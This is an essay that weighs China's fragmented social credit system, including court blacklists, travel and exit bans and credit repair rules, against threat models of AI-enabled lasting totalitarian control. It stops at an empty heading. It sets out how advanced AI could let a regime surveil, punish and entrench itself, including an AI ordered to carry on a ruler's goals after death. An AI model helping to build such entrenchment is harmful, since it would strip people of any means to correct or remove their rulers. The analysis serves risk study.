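# How closely does algorithmic social scoring match the threat of AI-enabled authoritarian control?

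## China's social credit system and why it is compared with AI-run dictatorship

China's social credit system is a loose set of blacklists, compliance records, financial credit files and local points schemes. Chinese authorities use it mainly to make firms and people follow regulations, fulfill contracts and pay what they owe. It has no single national score for individuals. Ministries, courts, the central bank, city governments and, in a minor role, private companies run separate parts of the system. These parts often have little in common except the word "credit" (*xinyong*), which in Chinese covers general trustworthiness as well as creditworthiness.

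Outside China, politicians and journalists often cite the system as an early form of a state that watches everyone by machine, scores them and punishes people whose score falls. Some writers on the long-term risks of AI fear something larger, AI-enabled totalitarian control, in which advanced AI lets a small group monitor and direct a whole population and stay in power indefinitely.

### Four kinds of system with one name

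A blacklist names people or firms that an authority has found to have committed a specified violation, and those listed face set restrictions. Regulators keep blacklists for offences such as fraud, illegal dumping and the production of substandard medicine. The Supreme People's Court keeps the largest, the judgment defaulter list, for people and firms that have not obeyed a court judgment. At least ten million citizens are on some blacklist, and about nine million are on the court's, according to The China Story's essay *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*. Much of a blacklist's force comes from joint punishment, in which several agencies restrict a person or firm that one agency has blacklisted. The official slogan, as translated in Kuo's *Social Credit System in China* (2024), is "dishonest in one area, facing restrictions everywhere".

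The central bank, the People's Bank of China, keeps credit files that are much more ordinary. Its Credit Reference Centre collects records of borrowing and repayment and passes them to lenders. The centre's standard reports contain no score, as the China law specialist Jamie Horsley points out in *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real*, but it offers financial credit scores as a separate product.

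Private companies also run commercial scores. Ant Financial, a subsidiary of the online retailer Alibaba, launched the best-known one, Sesame Credit, in 2015. It turned customers' shopping and payment data into a three-digit number that brought perks on partner platforms. Users join by choice. In 2017 the central bank refused Sesame Credit a credit licence.

Points schemes are city or county programmes that raise or lower residents' scores for listed behaviours. Kuo counted at least 21 cities that had introduced one by May 2019, each with its own starting score, list of behaviours and ranks. The best known, in the small coastal city of Rongcheng, took points off for littering and jaywalking. In cities that scored such conduct, volunteers did the scoring, not AI, according to The China Story. The central government later restricted the schemes to rewards.

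The system mainly targets companies, the Berlin think tank MERICS found in *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, because the policy's main purpose was to raise public trust in products, services and markets. Each company has an 18-digit code under which agencies file its permits, penalties and irregularities. For individuals, the system largely deals with unpaid debts. Horsley writes that an adult who has never run a business, taken a loan or credit card, broken the law or defaulted on a judgment is unlikely to be in the database at all. In the 28 cities that the government had picked as models, MERICS counted just over 700,000 blacklisted people and companies, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the population. Some parts of the system have nothing to do with discipline, such as a government platform that shows lenders the credit records of small firms. Financial institutions had issued 37.3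 trillion yuan (about 5.2 trillion US dollars) in loans through it by February 2025, according to an official at a briefing reported by China's State Council.

### From bad debts to the guideline of March 2025

The project began around 2000 as a response to market disorder. Counterfeit goods were widespread, firms ignored regulations, and "triangular debts", in which each of three parties waits for another to pay, threatened the banks. The project was first called a "national credit system". According to The China Story, planners changed "national" to "social" in 2002 to signal that society, not just the government, would build it. The word did not refer to people's social conduct, although English readers naturally take it that way.

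The State Council, China's cabinet, set up a coordinating conference for the project in 2007. Its 14 members included the central bank, the tax administration, the ministries of finance and commerce, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency. According to Kuo, a Communist Party decision of 2011 widened the project's remit from commercial trust to social and political morality, and in 2012 the conference expanded to 35 members, including the Supreme People's Court and the party's Central Propaganda Department. The system started with debts and fake goods, but the idea that it should improve people as well as markets came from the party, not from abroad.

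The main blueprint followed in 2014, when the State Council issued a planning outline for the years to 2020. It aimed to improve honesty in government, business, society and the courts, but never defined social credit precisely. Five years later, when researchers asked local officials to explain the term, one replied, "Is it possible that you scholars can tell me?" Cities interpreted the term as they liked. Suining reportedly deducted points for petitioning the government and for comments online, and Suzhou planned penalties for cheating in video games. In *China's social credit score*, the MERICS analyst Vincent Brussee stresses that the main blueprints contained no plan for scoring individuals on a large scale, but he also notes that in late 2016 the State Council said it would explore a "personal integrity score management system". After local scoring systems drew criticism from Chinese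 lawyers and state media, the central government began pulling them back in 2019.

The *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System*, a guideline of 23 measures that the general offices of the party's Central Committee and the State Council published on 31 March 2025, sets out the current policy. It allows localities to evaluate individuals, but only as a reference for giving rewards, and forbids them to use private or non-credit information in these evaluations. Any penalty that reduces someone's rights must have a basis in laws or regulations. The NDRC is to unify credit repair, the procedure for having a negative record or blacklisting removed.

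Other measures point towards expansion. Agencies are to share credit records by default. New blacklists are to cover fields including the internet, real estate and the labour market. Officials are to strengthen "credit supervision" of live-streamers and people who publish on their own social media accounts, which brings the system close to controlling speech.

All this is a plan, and in the announcement by China's State Council, the NDRC named inconsistent rules and insufficient information sharing as remaining problems. A national social credit law was still not in force in January 2026, according to NPC Observer's page tracking the bill, *Social Credit System Development Law*. LexisNexis China's summary of an April 2026 State Council plan shows that the next big step is a unified evaluation of companies, not of people.

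### How the single score entered the world's imagination

Early reports had some factual basis. ChinaFile's *Why Are There No Credit Scores in China?* (2014) cited a state media story that the NDRC wanted a nationwide electronic system by 2017 to track each citizen's credit history. Two years later, ChinaFile asked experts *Is Big Data Increasing Beijing's Capacity for Control?* (2016). In October 2018, US Vice President Mike Pence described "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life".

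Horsley traces the confusion to several sources. Sesame Credit gave people scores based partly on their shopping habits and belonged to one of China's largest companies, so foreign reporters took it for a trial run of a government programme. Translators often rendered the Chinese term for credit reporting as "credit scoring", and a few dozen towns did compute scores. The popular picture therefore combines the blacklists' bans on air and rail travel, a few cities' point deductions for jaywalking, and a shopping platform's use of purchase data. These all existed, but no single AI joined them and worked out one number for each citizen.

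This composite picture has persisted. Brussee found claims such as "If your score drops to 950, you will be subject to re-education" in European parliamentary debates and online commentary. As recently as September 2026, Nesterenko told viewers of a Ukrainian television channel that AI street cameras, bank transactions and online behaviour all feed one giant database that rates every citizen around the clock (*Система соціального кредиту*, 2026).

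### The European ban on social scoring

The European Commission's draft AI Act, proposed in April 2021, prohibited social scoring by public authorities. Brussee wrote in *China's digital paradox* that the Commission "appeared inspired by Western depictions" of the Chinese system. The Council and the European Parliament later extended the ban to private companies.

The final rule, Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act, has applied since 2 February 2025. It prohibits selling, deploying or using an AI system that rates or sorts people over time by their social behaviour or by known, inferred or predicted personal traits, if the resulting score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, is out of proportion to what the person did, or occurs in a social context unrelated to the one in which the data arose. A welfare agency that scores claimants on unrelated data such as their origin or race would break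 the rule, according to Commission guidance reported in BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers*. Ordinary credit scoring, insurance risk scoring and fraud detection remain lawful if they use relevant data and proportionate safeguards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

The European ban on social scoring fits the Chinese system only in part. Joint punishment is a clear case of what the ban targets, bad treatment in unrelated contexts, because a person who ignores a court judgment over a debt cannot buy a plane ticket. But a blacklist that officials fill in by hand involves no AI system, so the ban would not cover it. There were closer matches in Europe. Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Ban Social Scoring* (2023) cited SyRI, a Dutch government tool, since abandoned, that combined housing,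 employment, benefit and debt records to flag people for fraud investigations. China has joined a UN pledge against using AI for social scoring.

### The myth and the restrictions

Scholars who call the popular picture a myth have the stronger case about what exists. Brussee describes a system that is fragmented, barely digitised and mostly about business. Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar whose site China Law Translate publishes many of the rules in English, takes a similar view. MERICS called social credit the least digitised of China's technology-driven monitoring programmes and said staff often worked with Excel sheets and the messaging app WeChat. Brussee also doubts that a universal score would be useful to Beijing, because a number that mixed debts, traffic offences and opinions would be too opaque to act on, and the state already has covert tools for the few people it wants to suppress.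 He gives the example of Alibaba, which held the highest possible company credit score in its home province while regulators were pursuing it for monopolistic behaviour.

None of these writers calls the system harmless, and critics cite actual cases. MERICS reports that officials in Inner Mongolia threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools that had switched to teaching in Mandarin. The city of Anqing blacklisted a resident for "causing panic" with a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid-19 patient. Horsley mentions a student who wrongly lost a university place because of his father's unpaid bank loan. The system enforces every law, including those on censorship. The dangers Kuo lists include wider state control, disproportionate punishment, discrimination, loss of privacy and weak due process, none of which requires a score or an algorithm.

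Critics also worry about what the state could build on this base. Horsley rejected the myth but wrote that nobody could rule out a future citizen score with opaque algorithms and political uses. Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University in China, gave a similar warning in October 2026. Lin argued that AI could turn rating systems from a way to manage risk into a tool for behavioural surveillance unless the state limits them, as IANS reported in *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026). This is a forecast, and Lin agrees with Brussee that today's system is fragmented.

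The two camps disagree less about the facts than about how well the system's present weakness predicts its future, which depends on the cause of that weakness. In Brussee's account, Chinese digital projects move quickly when leaders see a threat to the regime, and slowly when they have to track many things at once or involve many departments and regions. He argues that building the technical architecture is easier than designing a system that suits every department's interests and getting officials to use it consistently. If he is right, better software alone would change little. But some of what he describes is drudgery, such as low-skilled staff passing handwritten notes around. Capable AI, meaning AI that can do most of the work of a clerk, analyst or official with little supervision, might take that over.

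A regime that wanted AI-enabled totalitarian control would have to watch people, combine their records, judge and predict their behaviour, punish them, staff the system and make it last. The obstacles differ between these tasks, so a general verdict on the comparison would hide important differences. For each task, we need to ask what the scenario requires, what Chinese authorities have built rather than just announced or advertised, what stopped them from going further, and whether capable AI would remove that obstacle.

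## What lasting AI-enabled totalitarian control would require

Writers on long-term risk call the feared outcome stable totalitarianism. Stephen Clare's 2024 article *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, written for the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, sets out the argument in full. A totalitarian regime forces everyone to submit completely to the state, and a stable one would do so for centuries or millennia. Most totalitarian regimes so far have lasted only a few decades.

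To ruin humanity's whole future, a totalitarian regime would have to emerge, dominate the world or a large part of it, and then entrench itself. The first step is easy to imagine, since about half the world's countries are autocracies. The second could happen through conquest or the capture of a great power or some future world government. Entrenchment is much harder. In the past, foreign enemies defeated these regimes, their own people resisted them, or they loosened their control and collapsed after a leader died or stepped down. A permanent regime would have to end external competition, internal resistance and political change.

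Advanced AI might help a regime deal with foreign rivals, internal resistance and succession. A state whose AI was far ahead of its rivals' could conquer them or threaten them into obedience. Surveillance and lie detection could expose resistance movements while they were still small. Rulers have already tried to delay succession by living longer, and Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions of state dollars on life extension. A dictator could instead put an AI in charge of the army, the police and the cyber forces, and order it to pursue the same goals after the dictator's death. Error-correcting software, many copies and regular moves to new hardware would keep those goals from changing over time.

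80,000 Hours roughly estimates that, over the next century, there is a 25 per cent chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone tries it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt gains a decisive advantage over rivals and succeeds. Multiplied, these come to about 0.3 per cent, or about 3 per cent if the last figure were 50 per cent. An earlier version of the article gave roughly 1 in 30,000, according to David Althaus, who studies risks from malevolent leaders, so the published estimate has risen about ninetyfold. Althaus thinks it considerably more likely that a totalitarian regime will control some non-trivial part of humanity's future. The economist Bryan Caplan's estimate is also higher, at 5 per cent for a totalitarian world government that arises within a thousand years and lasts at least a thousand years.

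In the path most relevant to a comparison with China, the government of one large country could use surveillance and AI to entrench its rule over its own people, without conquering other countries. It could buy, copy or steal the technology. 80,000 Hours suggests that control of one powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. The 0.3 per cent estimate does not properly cover this path, because the last step in the calculation requires a decisive advantage over rivals.

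### Amodei's four tools

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes in more detail how such a regime would work. He assumes what he calls powerful AI, which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. That is a much stronger assumption than capable AI, which only has to match a competent official.

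The first tool he describes is the fully autonomous weapon. Millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled locally by an AI and coordinated by a stronger one, could defeat any army and follow every citizen. Powerful AI would design better drones and speed up their manufacture. It would also replace human soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

A government using powerful AI for surveillance could probably break into almost any computer system, then read and interpret the world's electronic communications, and perhaps spoken conversations too if it had enough recording devices. From this material it could list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never said so, and detect disloyalty before it spreads. Governments could already record far more conversations than their staff could sort through. AI would add the ability to transcribe and interpret those recordings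 and check them against one another.

Amodei's example of AI propaganda is a personal agent that gets to know someone over years and uses that knowledge to shape all their opinions. He thinks this could in effect brainwash many people, perhaps most. His evidence is that today's models already have a strong psychological influence on some users, as with "AI girlfriends". This is the weakest of his four cases, because influence over some users, many of whom sought out a companion, doesn't show that AI could control the political beliefs of a whole population.

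The last tool is an AI strategic adviser, which Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck" after the Prussian statesman. Copies of the AI would plan diplomacy, military strategy, research and economic policy, and work out how best to use the other three tools.

Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most worrying possible user, ahead of democracies with strong AI, other undemocratic states with large data centres, and AI companies. He cites China's AI-based surveillance, including its use against the Uyghurs, and the propaganda it is believed to spread through TikTok. He does not cite blacklists or scores. He has a commercial interest, since his company competes with Chinese developers and he wants to stop chip sales to them, although he concedes that firms like his own need watching too.

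Amodei argues that powerful AI might find a way around nuclear deterrence, and that only comparably powerful AI could provide defences against an AI-armed conqueror. He is answering people who expect nuclear weapons to deter such a conqueror, or defences to improve along with attacks. Even if several AI powers balanced one another, each government could still repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI of its own.

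The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, gave powerful AI less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. He also objected that such AI would immediately start building stronger AI, so it makes little sense to ask what a ruler would do with a fixed version over several years. The scenario also depends on the AI obeying the ruler. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explicitly assumes this but acknowledges that it is "a tall ask".

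### Bostrom's price for watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the cost of universal monitoring, though for a different purpose. He asked what states would have to do if a future invention let almost anyone destroy a city. Deterrence would fail because a few people would use the invention whatever the penalty, so the police would have to catch every attempt during preparation.

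"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings in real time. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a monitoring station staffed around the clock. An officer there watches and listens, and can question the wearer through the tag or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles.

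Bostrom wrote that if the cost fell to about 140 US dollars per person per year, the system could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He thought it might even save money by preventing so much ordinary crime. He assumed the $140 figure rather than estimating it. He gave no price for a tag, no number of officers and no wages, and he wrote in a note that the details are only illustrations.

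For China's 1.4 billion people, $140 each comes to $196 billion a year, roughly 1 per cent of the country's annual output. A large state could afford that. Whether $140 would be enough depends heavily on how often the software raises an alarm. Suppose it flags each wearer once a week and an officer spends ten minutes on each alarm. The reviews would take about 12 billion hours a year, or nearly seven million full-time officers. At $15,000 a year each, their pay alone would be about $100 billion, half the budget. With one alarm per person per year, about 130,000 officers would be enough. These inputs are invented, but they show that the software's accuracy matters as much as the price of cameras.

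The sum also includes no separate amount for the response units, the sensors inside buildings or the people who supervise the officers, and it doesn't include the cost of making 1.4 billion people wear the tag. It also covers a different kind of detection from the kind needed to find dissent. Bostrom wanted to stop acts that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose, and someone building a weapon handles unusual objects in unusual ways. Two colleagues complaining about a corrupt mayor look like any other two colleagues, so the AI would have to understand what they meant, as in Amodei's surveillance tool, and perhaps whether they intended to act on it.

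Bostrom said that the danger of mass destruction gives one additional reason to develop such powers, but he did not recommend the system or judge whether that reason outweighs the objections. He warned that even a system kept on standby would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a popular version of the argument, Bostrom and van der Merwe also warn that better social control could protect despotic regimes from rebellion. 80,000 Hours thinks that people who say Bostrom advocates a global surveillance state have misread him.

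### Six requirements and how to test them

The scenario has six requirements: watching people, joining records about them, judging them and predicting their behavior, punishing them, staffing the system, and making it last. Each needs a test that requires more evidence than a plan or a sales brochure.

Lasting totalitarian control would require surveillance of people whom nobody suspects. Any state with enough officers can follow a known dissident, but it would also have to notice an ordinary resident who has just started to talk to the neighbours. If asked about a hundred adults chosen at random, a state that met this requirement could say where nearly all of them went the day before, whom they met and what they discussed, including those who had left their phones at home. Outsiders cannot run this test in an authoritarian country, and camera counts show only how much a state could record,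 so outsiders have to rely on traces such as leaked police files, or court cases in which the police learned of a small private meeting without an informant.

Much of what a state knows about someone sits in data silos, sets of records that one agency holds and others cannot readily use. Joining them means an official can enter one identity number and, within minutes and without asking permission, see current records from banks, railways, hospitals and police in other provinces. The speed of corrections is a good check on whether the records are joined. If a court takes someone off a blacklist and the railway still refuses to sell them a ticket weeks later, the agencies are still exchanging copies instead of using the same current records.

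Judging means deciding whether something a person did counts as an offence or as disloyalty. Prediction is harder because the person has not yet acted. A fair test would be to seal the system's forecasts in advance and later compare them with who organised a protest, a strike or a banned group. The system would have to find most of the organisers, including ones the local police did not already know, and flag few enough other people for the police to deal with. Arrests cannot confirm the forecasts, because if the police detain everyone on the list, nobody learns which of them would have protested.

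In the scenario, the punishment for disloyalty reaches people quickly, wherever they live, and makes them stop. The Chinese courts' flight bans fall short of this because people can live without flying and the bans are for disobeying a court. The best evidence of sufficient punishment would be a comparison between similar critics, some marked by the system and some missed by it. The penalties would be working if the marked critics gave up organising while the others carried on, but not if the marked critics also carried on, for example by borrowing a relative's phone.

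Today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and Amodei argues that AI would remove this limit. One could test whether a real system has done so by counting the people who must cooperate for it to run for a month, then examining what happens when many of them stall, take bribes or refuse. A city that replaced its clerks with software but still relied on local police for every arrest would have removed only some of its dependence on people. Cheaper administration is useful to any government, but Amodei's scenario requires that the ruler no longer need the consent of the people who run the system.

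Durability is the only requirement that nobody can observe in full, because the claim is about centuries. Partial evidence would come from a regime that survived its leader's death, a deep recession, a lost war or a split at the top with its policies unchanged, if investigators could trace its survival to AI. That link matters because some regimes last a long time without AI. North Korea has no significant AI industry, yet the Kim dynasty had ruled for 76 years, through two successions, when 80,000 Hours published its profile.

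### A harsh state and one that nobody can remove

A government could meet the other five requirements and still fall. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population, but a foreign army drove it from power after four years. East Germany watched its people more closely than almost any state before it. Schneier's *The Changing Economics of Surveillance* quotes Cory Doctorow's figure of one informant for every 50 or 60 people under watch. But the East German regime collapsed once Moscow would no longer use force to save it.

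The Soviet Union broke up a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and loosened the system from the top. Surveillance of ordinary citizens does not protect a regime from a leader who wants change, and it offers little protection from a foreign army. Lock-in means that a regime or its values can no longer be changed from inside or outside. To achieve it, a regime would have to control its own future leaders and keep foreign powers out. More cameras or stricter blacklists would make a state harsher, and perhaps harder to overthrow, but would not bring it close to lock-in.

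### What scoring could contribute

A scoring system could contribute most to three of the requirements. It can join records, because every entry needs a common identity number and a shared file. Agencies can also use it to judge past conduct by sorting people into ranks or lists, and to punish people by attaching restrictions to those ranks or lists.

Social scoring contributes little to surveillance because a score only combines what cameras, officials, companies or neighbours have already reported. If volunteers report littering to a city, converting their reports into points gives officials no new information. A total of past offences is also not a forecast, although an analyst could use the same data to make one. Scoring makes the staffing problem worse by creating extra work, unless software collects and checks the entries. It also can't settle who takes over when a leader dies.

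Social scoring does not provide weapons or military dominance, nor the propaganda and strategic advice that Amodei describes. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political sources, which are often surprisingly independent of one another. A powerful FBI official, for example, may find it hard to become rich or famous. Social credit gives Chinese officials political power over individuals, and some economic power where it affects loans and contracts, but even a perfect national system would not give the party military power.

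Even if every Chinese scoring project failed, that would barely weaken Amodei's scenario, because an AI that can read people's messages and infer their loyalties does not need a scoring system.

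## Court blacklists and travel bans

The judgment defaulter list is the part of the social credit system closest to automatic punishment. After a court adds someone's name, booking systems across the country block that person from buying plane or high-speed train tickets.

### From an unpaid bill to a refused ticket

In August 2026 a court in Tumed Right Banner, a county in Inner Mongolia, ordered a debtor surnamed Zhang to pay 30,000 yuan (roughly 4,000 US dollars) for goods. Zhang stalled, so the court issued a consumption restriction order, which bans a debtor from expensive travel and other luxuries. Zhang ignored the order until the system rejected several attempts to book high-speed rail tickets for a holiday. Zhang then telephoned the court's credit repair office, where staff checked Zhang's assets and payment record and decided Zhang had not tried to hide money. Zhang paid in full,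 the court lifted the restriction, and the office closed the file on the second working day after the application. This account comes from Baotou News's *Punishment with Force, Repair with Warmth* (2026), an admiring piece in local state media, so it probably shows the procedure at its smoothest.

Baotou News mentions a restriction order but no blacklisting. Courts often use both against the same debtor, but they are separate measures. A listing begins when a creditor with an unpaid judgment asks the court to enforce it. The court sends the debtor an enforcement notice, which must warn of the risk of listing. If the debtor still doesn't comply, the court decides whether a legal ground for listing applies and serves a written decision. It then publishes the debtor's name, gender, age and identity card number, along with the debt and an account of the misconduct, according to China Justice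 Observer's *7 Tips on the List of Dishonest Judgment Debtors in Chinese Courts* (2018). For a company, it publishes the 18-digit code and the legal representative's name.

Railways and airlines in China tie each ticket to the passenger's identity number, so their systems only have to check whether that number carries a restriction. Debtors under the ban may not fly, book soft sleeper berths on trains or the better cabins on ships, stay in star-rated hotels, or buy property, as Huanqiu's *How Can People under Spending Restrictions Still Take Trains and Planes?* explains. They can still take slow trains.

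The Supreme People's Court's 2017 rules contain six grounds for listing. A court lists debtors who:

- can pay but refuse to;
- obstruct enforcement with forged evidence, violence or threats;
- evade it through sham lawsuits or by hiding property;
- break the rules on reporting their property;
- violate a consumption restriction order;
- refuse without good reason to carry out a settlement reached during enforcement.

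Debtors who can pay but refuse stay on the list indefinitely. Those listed on other grounds stay for two years, and the court can add one to three more for serious violence or for several kinds of misconduct at once. An indefinite listing ends when the debtor pays or carries out a settlement, or when the creditor asks for removal and the court agrees. It also ends if the court has closed the case for lack of assets and more than two later online searches have found none. A debtor who has given the court sufficient security, or whose frozen property covers the debt, should not be listed for refusing to pay.

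### How many people the courts list

Brussee's estimate of about nine million citizens on the list now looks slightly high. Xi Danni (2026) reported for the state broadcaster CCTV that courts added 2.34 million entries in 2025 and removed 2.67 million through credit repair, and that removals had exceeded new entries for seven quarters in a row. These figures count entries, so someone with three unpaid judgments can appear three times. The number of people on the list fell by 5.2 per cent in 2025, after its first ever fall in 2024, according to the Supreme People's Court's work report of March 2026. If nine million was right for the end of 2024, about 8.5 million people were on the list a year later.

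The court attributes the fall to a change in whom it lists. Courts are no longer supposed to list people who have no property to seize, and they can give a grace period to debtors who are willing to pay and may later be able to.

By March 2018 the courts had blocked 10.1 million purchases of plane tickets and 3.9 million of high-speed rail tickets, according to China Justice Observer's *How Does China's System of Dishonest Judgment Debtors Operate?* (2019). They had made just under ten million blacklist entries by then, or about one for each blocked plane ticket purchase. The ticket totals are more than eight years old and count blocked purchases rather than people.

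### Why this blacklist works across the whole country

Brussee's explanation in The China Story is that a single institution with a clear remit, the Supreme People's Court, manages the list. The court doesn't have to negotiate a definition of "credit" with dozens of ministries. The trigger for listing someone also helps, because a court file already records who owes what to whom and whether the deadline has passed. Enforcing the travel ban then means comparing two sets of identity numbers, which needs neither AI nor a score.

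Even so, the court needed several years to get other bodies to act on its list. It opened the database in October 2013. An early report, South China Morning Post's *China's high court orders blanket ban to deny debt defaulters jobs, travel*, counted 55,920 defaulters on the list and described a new memorandum between the court and the national railway company. Meanwhile, the backlog of unpaid judgments grew from 3.4 million cases in 2013 to 4.8 million by 2015. The Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court & 43 other central institutions commit to punishing judgment debtors* (2016) reported that the court and 43 other central institutions had committed that year to punishing defaulters jointly. A national policy document that September set an end-of-year deadline for the relevant authorities to connect to a shared defaulter database, according to Xinhua (2016).

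Joint punishment now extends well beyond tickets. The NDRC's *National Basic List of Punishment Measures for Dishonesty* (2025) bars judgment defaulters from government procurement, from jobs in the civil service and state-owned firms, and from founding financial companies or issuing bonds. By July 2018, authorities in Chongqing alone had stopped defaulters from serving as company executives 17,282 times and kept 2,400 firms out of public bidding. These bans probably rely more on people to enforce them than the ticket ban does, since somebody has to look up the applicant.

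The NDRC's list is also meant to restrain officials. It contains 14 kinds of punishment across all the blacklists, and public bodies may not go beyond them unless a law, a regulation or a central policy document allows it. A ministry also may not start a blacklist in a new field on its own authority. The list took effect in March 2025 and is valid for two years under the NDRC's accompanying notice.

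### Does it make people pay?

The courts say 18.85 million debtors had paid under pressure from the blacklist by early 2026. The figure is a running total with no comparison group, so it cannot show how many paid because of the list. Some would have paid anyway once the court froze their bank accounts. A better test would compare debtors in courts that list people quickly with similar debtors in courts that list them slowly.

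The courts' collection figures suggest that the sanction has clear limits. Courts took on 6.18 million enforcement cases in the first half of 2026, 10 per cent more than a year earlier (Supreme People's Court, 2026). They fully enforced 41 per cent of cases and recovered 51 per cent of the money, using account freezes and the threat of prison as well as travel bans. In 2025 courts convicted 4,461 people of refusing to obey a judgment, far fewer than the 2.34 million new entries on the blacklist.

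The ticket check also misses people. A court in Xixia County, Henan, blacklisted a man surnamed Hu in 2023 over a contract debt of more than 370,000 yuan. In August 2025 he flew from Beijing to Chengdu on urgent business, then returned by slow train, in keeping with the restrictions. The court later found out, fined him 500 yuan and told him to apply for a temporary exemption next time, Xinhua Daily Media Group (2026) reported. In January 2026 a court in the small city of Fu'an, Fujian, published the names of more than 100 people who had flown despite their restrictions, which suggests that the match between court and airline records is good but far from complete.

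### Small debts, children and critics

Some courts have used the list disproportionately. Brussee describes companies that courts blacklisted over an unpaid fine of 500 yuan, about 70 dollars, which stopped their executives from flying or leaving the country. In July 2018 a district court in Hengshui, Hebei, proposed that seven private schools refuse to enrol defaulters' children and send away those already there. According to a Chinese news report cited by China Justice Observer, 23 debtors then repaid more than 1.4 million yuan. The threat apparently worked, but it punished children for their parents' debts and caused a public argument about the right to education.

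Courts have also blacklisted critics and lawyers. Human Rights Watch publicised the case of Li Xiaolin, a lawyer who could not buy a plane ticket home from a work trip in 2016 because a court had judged his court-ordered apology insincere. The investigative journalist Liu Hu could not fly after he lost a defamation case. Both bans followed court judgments, and no algorithm picked the men out for their opinions. But the party controls the courts, and anyone whom a court can order to apologise or pay damages for something they wrote can end up on the list through the same process.

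### Getting a record removed

To get off the blacklist, judgment defaulters go back to the court that listed them. Under the 2016 policy, they were to be removed within three days of complying, but banks' copies of the data have sometimes been weeks out of date.

The NDRC's common rules on credit repair for fines and regulators' blacklists took effect on 1 April 2026. They sort negative records into three levels, as the law firm CMS explains in *Corporate Reputation in China*.

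| Level | Typical triggers | How long the record stays public |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A warning or a small fine | Up to three months, or not at all |
| General | A large fine or the confiscation of illegal gains | Three months to one year |
| Serious | An extremely large fine, loss of a licence, or a place on a blacklist for serious offenders | One to three years |

A firm can apply to repair its record once the minimum period has passed. It must have corrected the violation, met its obligations and publicly vouched for its documents. It applies through the government's Credit China website, and a reply is due within ten working days, or twenty in a complex case. When the maximum period ends, the record is removed without an application. A firm that submits false documents gets a new record for three years, during which it cannot repair the old one. The plan behind these rules, described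 in gov.cn's *China rolls out plan to improve credit repair system* (2025), also lets firms object to a record or appeal against a refusal.

Repair takes a record off public display without erasing it. The state newspaper Economic Daily, in *There Is No Easy Door to Credit Repair* (2026), explained that the entry's status changes from "unrepaired" to "repaired". CMS notes that platform operators may no longer use the removed record or share it with agencies and other institutions. This is a real protection, but it depends on an access rule that a later government could change while the record was still on file.

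Much of this work is already automatic. In Beijing, 285,000 businesses completed credit repair in the first half of 2026, according to National Business Daily's *How Can Companies Remedy a Bad Credit Record?* (2026). Some never had to apply. For example, if a firm is on the register of abnormal businesses for missing its annual report, the system needs only fixed rules to remove it when the report arrives.

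### New blacklist rules in 2026

Several regulators rewrote or introduced blacklists during 2026. The market regulator's new rules took effect on 15 July. According to LexisNexis' *SAMR Issues Administrative Measures for the List of Entities* (2026), investigators who decide on a fairly severe penalty must then check whether the case also meets the conditions for blacklisting. If it does, they must pass it to the credit supervision office, which makes the entry. New grounds for blacklisting include transporting cooking oil by road without a permit, refusing to recall defective "special equipment" (a legal category that includes lifts and boilers), and serious fraud in a firm's public disclosures.

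An official of the regulator told CCTV News (2026) that firms on this list have trouble winning public contracts and getting bank loans. The penalty notice must warn a firm of the planned listing, and the firm can object, ask for an administrative review or sue. After a year on the list, it can apply for repair if it has remedied the violation and received no further severe penalty.

The financial regulator's first blacklist rules followed on 1 October. They cover people and firms that obtained loans by fraud or licences by deceit or bribery, and institutions that have lost their licences, according to Economic Information Daily (2026). Here too, the regulator must give notice beforehand, and early removal is possible after a year. Under the statistics bureau's revised rules, in force since 1 December, a firm that has seriously falsified data must wait a year, up from six months, before it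 can seek credit repair. But the bureau will no longer publish the names of the firm's managers, according to Securities Times (2026).

These rules make the blacklists tougher in some places and fairer in others, but do little to merge the lists. Each regulator still chooses its own offences and makes its own entries, almost all of them about business conduct.

### Exit bans without a score

Courts can also stop a debtor from leaving China. In March 2026 the same court in Tumed Right Banner was looking for a debtor surnamed Wang, who owed a company 100,000 yuan and seemed to have disappeared and to have no assets. Officers checked Wang's movements and found a trading firm with 20 employees and exports of about five million yuan a year. The court banned Wang from leaving the country. With several foreign orders about to fall through, Wang quickly paid, and the court lifted the ban.

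Border rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 restrict movement for different reasons. The authorities can stop citizens who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security from leaving China for six months to three years after they return, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026). They can also ban people from leaving for breaking technology import or export rules, if this endangers industrial or technological security. China's internet regulator said the rules were aimed at illegal cross-border activity and would not affect ordinary travellers.

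Wang could end the ban by paying a known sum, but someone barred from leaving on security grounds has no such option. Officials also have far more room to interpret "endangering national security" than an unpaid invoice. The exit ban is therefore the more serious tool for political control, and it involves no rating of any kind. To keep a particular engineer or activist in the country, a state needs only a name and border guards who can look it up.

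### What AI would add

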